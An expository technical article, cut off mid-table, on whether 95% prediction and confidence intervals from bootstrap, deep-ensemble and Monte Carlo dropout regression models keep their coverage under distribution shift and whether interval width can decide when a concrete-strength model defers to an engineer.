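# Coverage of uncertainty intervals under distribution shift, and its use in deciding when a model should defer

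## What does a 95% interval promise, and how could it tell a model to defer?

A model that estimates a quantity can return, along with its best estimate, an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability, usually 90% or 95%. People use these intervals to judge how far to trust an estimate, and to set rules for when the model should defer, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Both uses need the stated probability to be roughly right. It is most likely to be right on data that resemble the training data, but models are often used on data that differ from it.

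Concrete strength is a convenient example. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) is a public dataset of 1,030 tests. Each row lists the amounts of seven ingredients (cement, blast-furnace slag, fly ash, water and so on), the concrete's age when tested (1 to 365 days), and its strength in megapascals (MPa). A concrete producer could train a model on such data and estimate the strength of a new recipe without waiting weeks for it to cure. Because the concrete might be used in a bridge, the producer might add a rule that sends doubtful mixes to an engineer, who can order a test batch. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source model of this kind from the University of Illinois and Meta. The model was fitted to 533 strength measurements on 123 mixes, and it draws a 95% band around each predicted strength curve.

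### What the interval should contain

Write $x$ for a recipe and its age, and $f(x)$ for the true average strength of concrete made that way. Two cylinders cast from one recipe still break at different loads, because mixing, curing and testing vary. The measured strength is therefore $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model has only an estimate $\hat f(x)$, and its error on a new cylinder has two parts:

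$$y - \hat f(x) = [\,f(x) - \hat f(x)\,] + \varepsilon .$$

In the 1990s, Heskes's *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* used this split to separate two kinds of interval for neural networks. A confidence interval should contain $f(x)$, the true average, while a prediction interval should contain $y$, the strength of the next cylinder. The prediction interval always encloses the confidence interval because it has to allow for both parts of the error.

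If the two parts are independent, their variances add up, a formula that *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) gives as

$$\sigma_y^2 = \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 .$$

The noise variance (also "aleatoric uncertainty") is the spread of outcomes that would remain if the true function were known. The model variance ("epistemic uncertainty") is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, attribute a neural network's model variance to the finite, noisy sample of training data and to chance in training, such as random starting weights. More data can shrink the model variance but not the noise variance. Three popular methods for neural networks, the bootstrap, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, estimate model variance from the disagreement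 among several versions of a network.

In an invented example, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 MPa for every mix, and the model's own standard deviation is 1 MPa for a familiar recipe and 4 MPa for an unusual one. The combined standard deviations are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ MPa and 5 MPa. With normally distributed errors, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so the prediction intervals are ±6.2 MPa for the familiar mix and ±9.8 MPa for the unusual one. The confidence intervals are ±2.0 MPa and ±7.8 MPa. Using the confidence interval as a prediction interval would be a serious mistake for the familiar mix, because more than half of all new cylinders would fall outside ±2.0 MPa. Confusing the two is common, and Baten and colleagues, for example, call the same shaded bands both confidence intervals and prediction intervals.

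Strictly, the 95% describes a procedure rather than any single interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment indefinitely, collecting new data, training the network and computing an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the target value. In practice, they instead train once and check the intervals on many new cases.

### Checking the stated share

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that the intervals should contain, such as 95%. Empirical coverage is the share that they did contain on a given dataset. For $n$ cases with outcomes $y_i$ and intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$,

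$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for an outcome inside its interval and 0 for one outside. If a laboratory breaks 200 new cylinders and 182 land inside, empirical coverage is 91%. Chance alone moves this figure a little. With 200 independent cases and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 91% would be a fairly clear shortfall and 94% would mean nothing.

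The same check does not work for confidence intervals on real data, because it needs the true average $f(x)$, which nobody knows. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point this out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* and add a less obvious difficulty. Suppose the true function is a straight line through the origin, $f(x) = ax$, and we have a correct 95% confidence interval for the slope $a$. In any one experiment, the resulting band contains the true line at every nonzero $x$ if the interval contains the true slope, and at none otherwise. The covered share is therefore 100% or 0%, even though the interval is correct. Because of these difficulties, most of the evidence on coverage concerns prediction intervals.

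That check tests the sum of the two variances, so an overestimate of the noise can hide an underestimate of the model variance. This compensation does little harm while new cases resemble old ones, but it can fail badly at unfamiliar inputs because model variance is the part that should grow there.

A method can also raise its coverage by widening its intervals. A range from 0 to 200 MPa would contain the strength of almost any mix but be useless to the engineer. Researchers therefore report width, the distance between the two ends of an interval, alongside coverage. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measure width in standard deviations of the training outcomes and, when two methods have equal coverage, prefer the method with narrower intervals. For models that choose among labels, they replace the interval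 with a prediction set, the smallest set of labels whose predicted probabilities add up to at least 95%, and measure width as the number of labels in the set.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one mix

An empirical coverage of 95% leaves open where the misses fall. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 mixes, and in a tenth of them slag replaces most of the cement:

| Mixes | Tested | Inside the interval | Empirical coverage |
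|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| Slag-rich | 100 | 80 | 80.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The total is exactly as stated, yet one slag-rich mix in five falls outside its interval. Coverage averaged over all cases is marginal coverage, and coverage at one particular input is conditional coverage. With $C(x)$ for the interval at input $x$, the two requirements are

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } x .$$

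*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. Less extreme failures arise easily. Sluijterman and colleagues built an example in which the noise varied with the input but the intervals had constant width. Empirical coverage was 65%, close to the nominal 68%, but the intervals were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

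An engineer assessing one slag-rich recipe would want conditional coverage. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it at every input without further assumptions. The training data almost never contain that exact recipe, so the interval has to be based on similar ones. Unless strength changes smoothly between recipes, it could jump at this one. A method that must work for every possible relation between recipe and strength has to allow for jumps of any size, so its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

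Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall meet it, because even if every miss fell in one such group, they would miss at most 5% of that group's cases. With normal errors, these intervals are about 43% wider than 95% ones. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. Guarantees are easier to achieve for a restricted family of groups, such as patients similar to the one being treated, and under smoothness assumptions coverage can approach the target as data accumulate. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts later work on relaxed versions of the guarantee.

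The practical substitute is to pick a few groups and report the lowest empirical coverage among them. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) does this for 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Under a mild shift, the deep ensemble's intervals covered 91% of cases on average and 81% in its worst group.

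### How the data can change

Developers train and tune a model on source data, and the deployed model runs on target data. Distribution shift means that the two have different distributions, and its effect on coverage depends on how they differ.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the producer wins contracts for low-carbon concrete, and slag-rich recipes rise from a tenth of orders to half, while each recipe stays as strong as before. If coverage remains 80% for slag-rich orders and 96.7% for the rest, overall coverage falls from 95% to about 88%, because marginal coverage is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs. Uneven coverage can therefore go unnoticed on source data and still cause a shortfall after the shift. Intervals with 95% coverage at every input would have kept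 95% coverage overall.

Under conditional shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, if the producer switches slag suppliers, the recipe still lists the same weight of slag, but the new slag reacts differently, so identical inputs yield a different strength. Baten and colleagues warn that their model may not work well on materials unlike those in its training set, since it was built mainly by varying the proportions of a limited range of ingredients. The inputs may not reveal the change. Lawal and colleagues include a real case, in which a model for a street air-quality sensor was trained on readings from before December and used through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, yet winter conditions and ageing had altered the relation between the sensor's response and the actual pollution.

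Source and target inputs may also not overlap. Lawal and colleagues trained on concrete specimens up to 28 days old and tested on older ones, so every prediction was an extrapolation. This is an extreme form of covariate shift, since the law by which concrete hardens need not have changed. Reweighting the source data cannot help, because it contains no specimens that old. Guaranteeing coverage for them requires information beyond the source data, such as the physics of hardening or a few new measurements.

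### From width to deferral

Kompa and colleagues say that, under shift, intervals should ideally keep high coverage and grow wider. Heskes had already concluded that a wide interval marks a region with few training data, where no prediction is reliable. This suggests a simple rule. Let $w(x) = u(x) - l(x)$ be the width of the interval at $x$, and choose a threshold $\tau$. The model answers if $w(x) \le \tau$ and defers if $w(x) > \tau$. With $\tau = 15$ MPa, the model gives the producer an estimate for the familiar mix, whose interval is 12.4 MPa wide, and defers to the engineer on the unusual mix, whose interval is 19.6 MPa wide. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, study threshold rules of this form for models that estimate quantities from images.

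Abstention means withholding a prediction, and deferral means passing the withheld case to a person or another system. Lawal and colleagues stress that abstention hands over the decision without resolving the uncertainty. Someone still has to review the case, order a measurement or use a cautious default.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to withhold a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot learn the right relation in some region, perhaps because outcomes there vary too much. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. An interval's width combines noise and novelty, but the engineer would treat them differently. A test batch adds knowledge about a novel recipe but does not make a variable recipe more consistent. Width can also miss ambiguity caused by a poorly fitting model. A straight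 line fitted to a curve makes systematic errors, which an interval built only from the two variances leaves out. Heskes assumed this bias was negligible and acknowledged that the assumption generally makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The share of cases that the model answers is its answer rate. Papers on selective prediction, the study of models that may abstain, usually call this share "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the coverage of intervals. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) both define the word that way, and the latter tests its method on the same 1,030 concrete specimens, among other data. A "coverage" of 0.8 in this sense means that the model answered 80% of the cases. It doesn't measure how often the intervals contained the measured strength. Gustafsson and colleagues write "prediction rate" instead.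 When a model abstains, interval coverage among the answered cases can differ from coverage among all cases.

The deferral rule uses only interval width, and correct coverage does not by itself make width informative. Conformal prediction sets interval width from errors on held-out data, and its simplest form gives every case the same width. On new data like the held-out data, those intervals contain at least 95% of outcomes on average, yet a width threshold would defer either every mix or none. Do intervals from the bootstrap, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout still contain the stated share of outcomes after the data shift? If they do, is their width a good basis for deciding which mixes go to the engineer?

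## How do the bootstrap, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce an interval?

The bootstrap, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout estimate model variance from the disagreement among several versions of a network. The part of the variance that this disagreement can include depends on what differs between the versions.

It has two causes, the finite sample and chance in training. The finite-data variance, $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$, is the variation between networks trained on different sets of cylinders. The optimisation variance, $\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2$, is the variation between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Networks that each predict an average strength can give identical predictions for a mix whose strength varies widely, so every method also needs a separate estimate of the noise.

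| Method | What differs between versions | Finite-data variance | Optimisation variance | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training data and starting weights | Included | Included | One network per resample, often dozens |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the data | Missing | Included | Usually 5 networks |
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble | Starting weights, then simulated outcomes | Included | Included | 5 networks and about 30% extra training |
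| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | Approximated, with a size that depends on the dropout rate | Missing | 1 network |

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates a fresh round of data collection by drawing cases from the existing dataset. With $n$ training cases, the steps are:

1. Draw $n$ cases at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
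2. Train a new network on this resample, from new random starting weights.
3. Repeat $B$ times and collect the predictions $\hat f^{(1)}(x), \dots, \hat f^{(B)}(x)$ for the input of interest.

Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, describes the usual ways to turn such a collection into a confidence interval. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the resampled predictions to the 97.5% quantile. The standard-error interval uses only their standard deviation $s_{\text{boot}}$ and assumes a normal shape, which gives $\hat f(x) \pm 1.96\, s_{\text{boot}}$. The basic interval starts from the differences $\hat f^{(b)}(x) - \hat f(x)$ between the resampled predictions and the original one. With $d_{0.025}$ and $d_{0.975}$ for the quantiles of these differences, it is

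$$[\,\hat f(x) - d_{0.975},\ \hat f(x) - d_{0.025}\,].$$

Suppose the original network predicts 40 MPa and the middle 95% of the resampled predictions lie between 38 and 44 MPa. The percentile interval is 38 to 44 MPa, and the basic interval is 36 to 42 MPa. The basic interval extends further below 40 because, if retraining on a resample tends to push predictions up, training on the original sample probably did too, so the truth is more likely to lie below 40 than above it. The two intervals coincide when the resampled predictions are symmetric around the original prediction.

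All of these intervals assume that the resampled predictions scatter around the original prediction in the same way that the original prediction scatters around the truth. Lam's formal condition is that both differences, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approach the same normal distribution centred on zero as $n$ grows. The distribution must be centred on zero because the resampled versions share any systematic error of the original network, so their spread does not reveal it.

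These are confidence intervals. To get a prediction interval, the developer also estimates the noise variance, for example by fitting a second model to the squared errors on held-out cases. The prediction interval is then $\hat f(x) \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_{\text{boot}}^2 + \hat\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$.

Since each version has both new data and a new starting point, the spread includes variance from both the finite data and the optimisation. But each network sees fewer distinct cases. The chance that $n$ draws miss a particular case is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e \approx 0.368$ as $n$ grows, so a resample holds on average about 63% of the distinct cases, or about 651 of the 1,030 concrete tests. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell found in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) that training their networks on resamples worsened performance.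 In simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues, the typical error of bootstrapped networks was often around 20% larger than that of an ensemble trained on all the data. A developer could keep the full-data network for the prediction and use the resampled ones only for the spread, but that spread would then describe networks trained on less information than the one making the prediction.

Bootstrapping also takes a lot of computing time. Estimating a 2.5% quantile requires many retrained networks, and bootstrapping a five-member ensemble with 50 resamples requires 250. Lam showed that far fewer resamples can still give valid intervals if the multiplier comes from a $t$ distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom, where $B$ is the number of resamples. The multiplier is about 2.0 for 50 resamples, 2.6 for 5 and 12.7 for 1, so using fewer resamples tends to make the interval wider.

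### Bootstraps that keep all the data

Resampling amounts to giving each case a whole-number weight, namely the number of times the draw picked it, and about 37% of the weights are zero. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, use a variant that replaces these counts with random positive weights $w_i$ that add up to $n$. Each network then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

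where $\ell$ is the loss on one case. Every case contributes, and earlier theory gives this version the same large-sample properties as ordinary resampling. It still requires $B$ training runs. To avoid them, Shin and colleagues train one network that takes the random weights as an additional input at its last layer, and vary the weights at prediction time.

The parametric bootstrap leaves the inputs alone and simulates new outcomes. After fitting a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, the developer draws

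$$y_i^{\text{new}} \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat f(x_i),\, \hat\sigma^2(x_i)\big)$$

for every training input and trains again on the simulated outcomes. For the concrete data, this is like recasting all 1,030 recipes and measuring them afresh. The ordinary or "naive" bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, whereas the parametric one depends on the fitted noise model. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is too small, the simulated datasets resemble each other too closely and the interval comes out too narrow. In exchange, every network trains on a full set of inputs.

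### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues dropped resampling altogether. They trained each network on the entire dataset and relied on random starting weights and a random order of the data to make the networks differ. They also gave each network a second output, so that member $m$ returns a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for one case is

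$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2} + \frac{\big(y - \mu_m(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second is large when the network makes a big error but predicts a small variance. For a group of similar cases, the loss is lowest when $\sigma_m^2$ equals their average squared error. The network can therefore learn that some mixes are more variable than others without noise variance labels. However, it learns the variance from its errors on the training data. If it overfits, those errors are smaller than its errors on new cases, and the variance it predicts will be too low.

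At prediction time, the method pools the $M$ normal distributions into one, with mean and variance

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The 95% prediction interval is $\mu_*(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma_*(x)$. The original recommendation was to use five networks, with the option of also training each one on slightly perturbed inputs. Five is still a common choice. Lawal and colleagues, for example, used five in their 2026 benchmark.

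Suppose five members predict the strength of a concrete mix one day after casting as 10, 11, 9, 10.5 and 9.5 MPa, and each gives a noise variance of 4. The mean is 10. The squared deviations from it are 0, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.5. The pooled variance is therefore $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$, and the prediction interval is $10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{4.5}$, or 10 ± 4.16 MPa.

### Leaving out the noise term

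Before deep ensembles, a common shortcut was to train several networks to predict only the mean and treat their disagreement as the total uncertainty. In the example, this gives $10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.5}$, or 10 ± 1.39 MPa. If the true average is 10 MPa and the noise variance is 4, cylinders have a standard deviation of 2 MPa. The interval then extends only 0.69 standard deviations to each side and would contain about 51% of outcomes, rather than the intended 95%. The full interval would contain about 96%.

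Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the same failure when predicting songs' release years. Five networks without a variance output produced 80% intervals that contained only 20% of the test outcomes. If the errors were normal with a constant spread, the networks' disagreement would be only about a fifth as large as their actual errors. Intervals from networks with a variance output contained close to the stated percentage of outcomes.

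Adding members does not solve the problem, because disagreement between members does not measure the missing noise. On the concrete data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared average negative log-likelihoods, a score that penalizes confident errors heavily and is better when lower. Five networks without a variance output scored 16.07 and ten scored 8.96, while a single network with a variance output scored 3.22 and five of them combined scored 3.06. The networks without a variance output were no worse at predicting the mean, with a typical error of 5.73 MPa, against 6.03 MPa for the deep ensemble. On simulated data from a naval gas turbine, networks without a variance output scored about as well as the deep ensemble, probably because those data contain very little noise.

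### What disagreement misses

The deep ensemble's disagreement term omits the finite-data variance. Sluijterman and colleagues show this by writing each member's prediction as the truth plus two errors:

$$\mu_m(x) = f(x) + e_{\text{data}}(x) + e_{\text{opt},m}(x).$$

The error $e_{\text{data}}$ has no index $m$. It comes from the particular cylinders that the laboratory happened to test, and all members learned from the same ones. The optimisation errors differ from member to member. Assume that all the errors average zero and are independent. Averaging the members then gives

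$$\mu_*(x) = f(x) + e_{\text{data}}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_{\text{opt},m}(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}\big(\mu_*(x)\big) = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2(x) + \frac{\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2(x)}{M}.$$

Adding members to a deep ensemble reduces the error from optimisation but not the error from having finite data. If the slag-rich cylinders in the training data happened to be unusually weak, every member will underestimate the strength of slag-rich concrete.

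Disagreement, by contrast, depends on the differences between members and their mean:

$$\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x) = e_{\text{opt},m}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} e_{\text{opt},k}(x).$$

The shared error cancels, so the expected disagreement is $\frac{M-1}{M}\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2$, which does not include $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$. This disagreement also overstates the optimisation part, because it measures how much single members vary, and their average varies less.

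Leaving out the finite-data variance makes the interval too narrow, overstating the optimisation variance makes it too wide, and either error can be the larger. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests to real data, then simulated datasets by treating the forests as the true function and noise. On their simulated concrete data, they estimated an average finite-data variance of 6.02 and an optimisation variance of 6.45. For five members, the variance of the ensemble mean would be $6.02 + 6.45/5 = 7.31$, whereas the expected disagreement is $0.8 \times 6.45 = 5.16$. A confidence interval built from disagreement would therefore be about 16% too narrow. On their simulated Boston house prices, the same calculation gives a variance of 1.21 and an expected disagreement of 1.22. This match is a coincidence, because the scatter between training runs has no fixed relationship to the scatter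 between samples.

The missing part can be large. In another simulation, based on protein data, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on identical outcomes and 50 more on outcomes simulated separately for each network. The first group varied only through optimisation, so the extra variance in the second group measured the finite-data part. With fewer than 5,000 training cases, the finite-data part was larger than the optimisation part. It then shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training cases, which is slower than the $1/N$ decline that standard theory predicts.

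This affects a prediction interval less when the noise is large relative to the model variance. In the five-member example, the noise variance is 4 and the disagreement is 0.5, so a moderate error in the model variance would barely change the width. The effect is greatest where model variance makes up most of the total, as it should for unusual mixes.

### The bootstrapped deep ensemble

One way to recover the missing variance would be to bootstrap the entire ensemble, at great cost. The bootstrapped deep ensemble, which Sluijterman and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates the finite-data variance by repeating only the last part of each member's training:

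1. Train $M$ members as in an ordinary deep ensemble, and save a copy of each when a share $r$ of its training remains. The experiments used $M = 5$ and $r = 30\%$.
2. For each member, simulate a new outcome at every training input from that member's own predicted mean and noise variance, as in the parametric bootstrap.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the remaining training on the simulated outcomes. Call the retrained member's prediction $\tilde\mu_m(x)$.
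4. Estimate the two variances separately:

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{data}}^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\tilde\mu_m(x) - \mu_m(x)\big)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2 .$$

Restarting late in training keeps the variances separate. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, and a network that starts from new random weights will probably end in a different one. Its prediction would then change because of both the new weights and the new data. A network that is already most of the way through training will usually stay in the same minimum, which the new outcomes have shifted slightly, so the change in its prediction mainly reflects the change in the data.

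The estimated model variance is $\hat\sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \hat\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2/M$. Suppose that after retraining, the five members in the example predict 11.5, 10, 9.5, 9 and 10.5 MPa, which are changes of 1.5, −1, 0.5, −1.5 and 1. The finite-data variance is then 1.35. The optimisation variance is 0.625, or 0.125 after division by five. The model variance is therefore 1.475 instead of 0.5, and with the same noise variance and multiplier the prediction interval widens from ±4.16 to ±4.59 MPa. The actual method gives a still wider interval, because it allows for the fact that five members give only a rough estimate of a variance. It draws the model error from a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, adds simulated normal noise, and uses quantiles of the total as the ends of the interval.

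The original members still make the predictions, so accuracy is the same as for the ordinary deep ensemble. Training takes about 30% longer, and each prediction requires running ten networks instead of five. Sluijterman and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals have at least their nominal coverage if the errors are normal and unbiased and the retraining reproduces the finite-data variance.

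In their own simulations, Sluijterman and colleagues found that those assumptions failed at some inputs, where all ensemble members shared a large systematic error. Retraining could not reveal the error because the retrained networks had it too. They also advise against using confidence intervals to recognise unfamiliar inputs, since the assumptions break down where training data are scarce. The correction therefore adds a missing source of variance, but interval width still does not reliably indicate whether an input is unfamiliar.

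### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the algorithm sets a random share of the network's units to zero, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally the developer switches dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on: the network processes the same input $T$ times with different units missing and returns predictions $\hat y_1(x), \dots, \hat y_T(x)$. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use their mean as the prediction and give the variance as

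$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t(x)^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t(x)\Big)^2 .$$

The last two terms together are the variance of the $T$ predictions, which represents model variance. The term $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance, which is the same for all inputs in this version. In many later versions, the network also predicts the noise variance for each input, as in a deep ensemble. Lawal and colleagues do this with 100 passes, adding the average predicted noise variance to the spread of the means.

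Gal and Ghahramani used Bayesian statistics to explain why switching off units at random gives information about what the data leave uncertain. A Bayesian treats the weights as unknown and seeks their posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network, so variational inference takes a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. Dropout corresponds to a family in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their learned values or all zero. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the distance between a member of this family and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model. Each random pass then uses weights drawn from the approximate posterior.

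On this reading, the spread approximates the uncertainty left by finite data. It omits optimisation variance because all $T$ versions come from a single training run. Sluijterman and colleagues report a similar explanation for the success of deep ensembles, that separately trained networks reach different minima while a Bayesian approximation may explore only one. Dropout has the advantage of needing little extra compute, since a network already trained with it needs only additional passes.

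### Does the dropout rate decide the width?

The variational argument finds the closest distribution within the dropout family, but if the developer fixes the dropout rate in advance, that family may contain nothing close to the posterior. A simplified last layer shows what then determines the spread. Let unit $j$ contribute $a_j$ to the output, let $p$ be the probability of dropping a unit, and scale up the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance between passes is

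$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{j} a_j^2 .$$

If $K$ units contribute equally to a prediction $\mu$, this variance equals $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mu^2}{K}$. With 50 units and a 10% dropout rate, a prediction of 40 MPa has a standard deviation of 1.9 MPa. If only one of these values changes, the standard deviation becomes 2.8 MPa with a 20% dropout rate, 3.8 MPa with a prediction of 80 MPa, or 0.4 MPa with 1,000 units. The formula does not include the number of training cases, though that number can affect the learned contributions $a_j$.

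Experiments on real networks, which are more complicated, have found the same tendencies. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) reports that dropout's estimate of model variance did not depend on the amount of training data or the variance of that data, but grew with the size of the output. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) describes networks trained on 1,000 cases at a dropout rate of 10%. The variance between passes fell towards zero as the hidden layer became wider, roughly in proportion to width to the power −0.7. The amount of data was the same at every width, so the reduction came from the architecture.

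*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof that the spread from dropout at a fixed rate need not narrow with more data. If every training case is copied 100 times, the average loss for any given weights stays the same, because each case still has the same share of the total. If the penalty on the weights also stays the same, training has the same optimum, and dropout produces exactly the same spread. A Bayesian who received 100 times as many independent observations would be far more certain. Osband and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but the principle matters for deferral because a developer who orders more test batches of an unusual mix expects the interval to narrow, and a fixed dropout rate does not ensure that it will.

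Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already accepted the premise and proposed a remedy. (The name comes from a probability distribution and has nothing to do with the building material.) With a fixed rate, they explain, a network can reduce its model variance only by shrinking its weights, yet it needs those weights to fit the data. Their method learns the rate along with the weights. For a single layer with $K$ units and weight matrix $\mathbf M$, the objective has the form

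$$-\,\text{average log-likelihood} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert \mathbf M\rVert^2 - K\,\mathcal H(p)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases, $l$ is a constant from the prior and $\mathcal H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the dropout decision. Entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate up. The likelihood pushes it down, because random deletions make the fit worse. Since the bracket has the factor $1/N$, the upward push fades as data accumulate. To learn $p$ by gradient descent, Gal and colleagues replaced the on-or-off decision for each unit with a smooth approximation.

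They tested the method on data simulated from a straight line plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 cases, the model variance fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

Learning the dropout rate answers the objection in principle. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that it improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close it is to the correct one. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression with a learned rate, dropout's uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data, as it should. For deep networks, the results were mixed. At two assumed noise levels, dropout rates that scored better on the variational objective also gave better predictions on test data. At a higher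 noise level, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout but predicted the test data less well.

Many users still choose the dropout rate by trial and error. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applies Monte Carlo dropout to language models that answer mathematical questions, and tries rates of 10%, 15% and 20% on 100 examples for every combination of model and dataset. The best rate varied, and four of the five models needed a higher rate on the hardest dataset than on the others. Lawal and colleagues tried four rates between 5% and 30%, using only source data. Such tuning can make the intervals about the right width for cases like those in the tuning set. But the same rate applies to every input, so raising it to suit the unusual mixes would also widen the intervals for the familiar ones.

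## Do the intervals reach their stated coverage when nothing has shifted?

Measuring how much a shift reduces coverage requires knowing the coverage without it. Researchers usually test this by setting aside a random part of a dataset, training on the rest and counting how many held-out outcomes fall inside their intervals. The 95% intervals from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout contained about 60% of outcomes in the 2021 comparison by Kompa and colleagues, but 96% in the 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. Most of that gap probably comes from the noise term, which only the second group included.

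### Intervals built from disagreement alone

Kompa and colleagues used nine public regression datasets, including the concrete data, and averaged their results over 20 splits of each. Their ensemble had 40 plain networks, and its interval ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the networks' predictions. For dropout, they passed each input through one network 200 times and took the same two quantiles. They also tested linear regression, whose standard prediction interval allows for noise. Widths are in standard deviations of the training outcomes.

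| Dataset | Ensemble coverage | Dropout coverage | Linear regression coverage | Ensemble width | Dropout width | Linear regression width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 59% | 60% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Concrete strength | 59% | 73% | 94% | 0.48 | 1.03 | 2.46 |
| Energy use of buildings | 87% | 80% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
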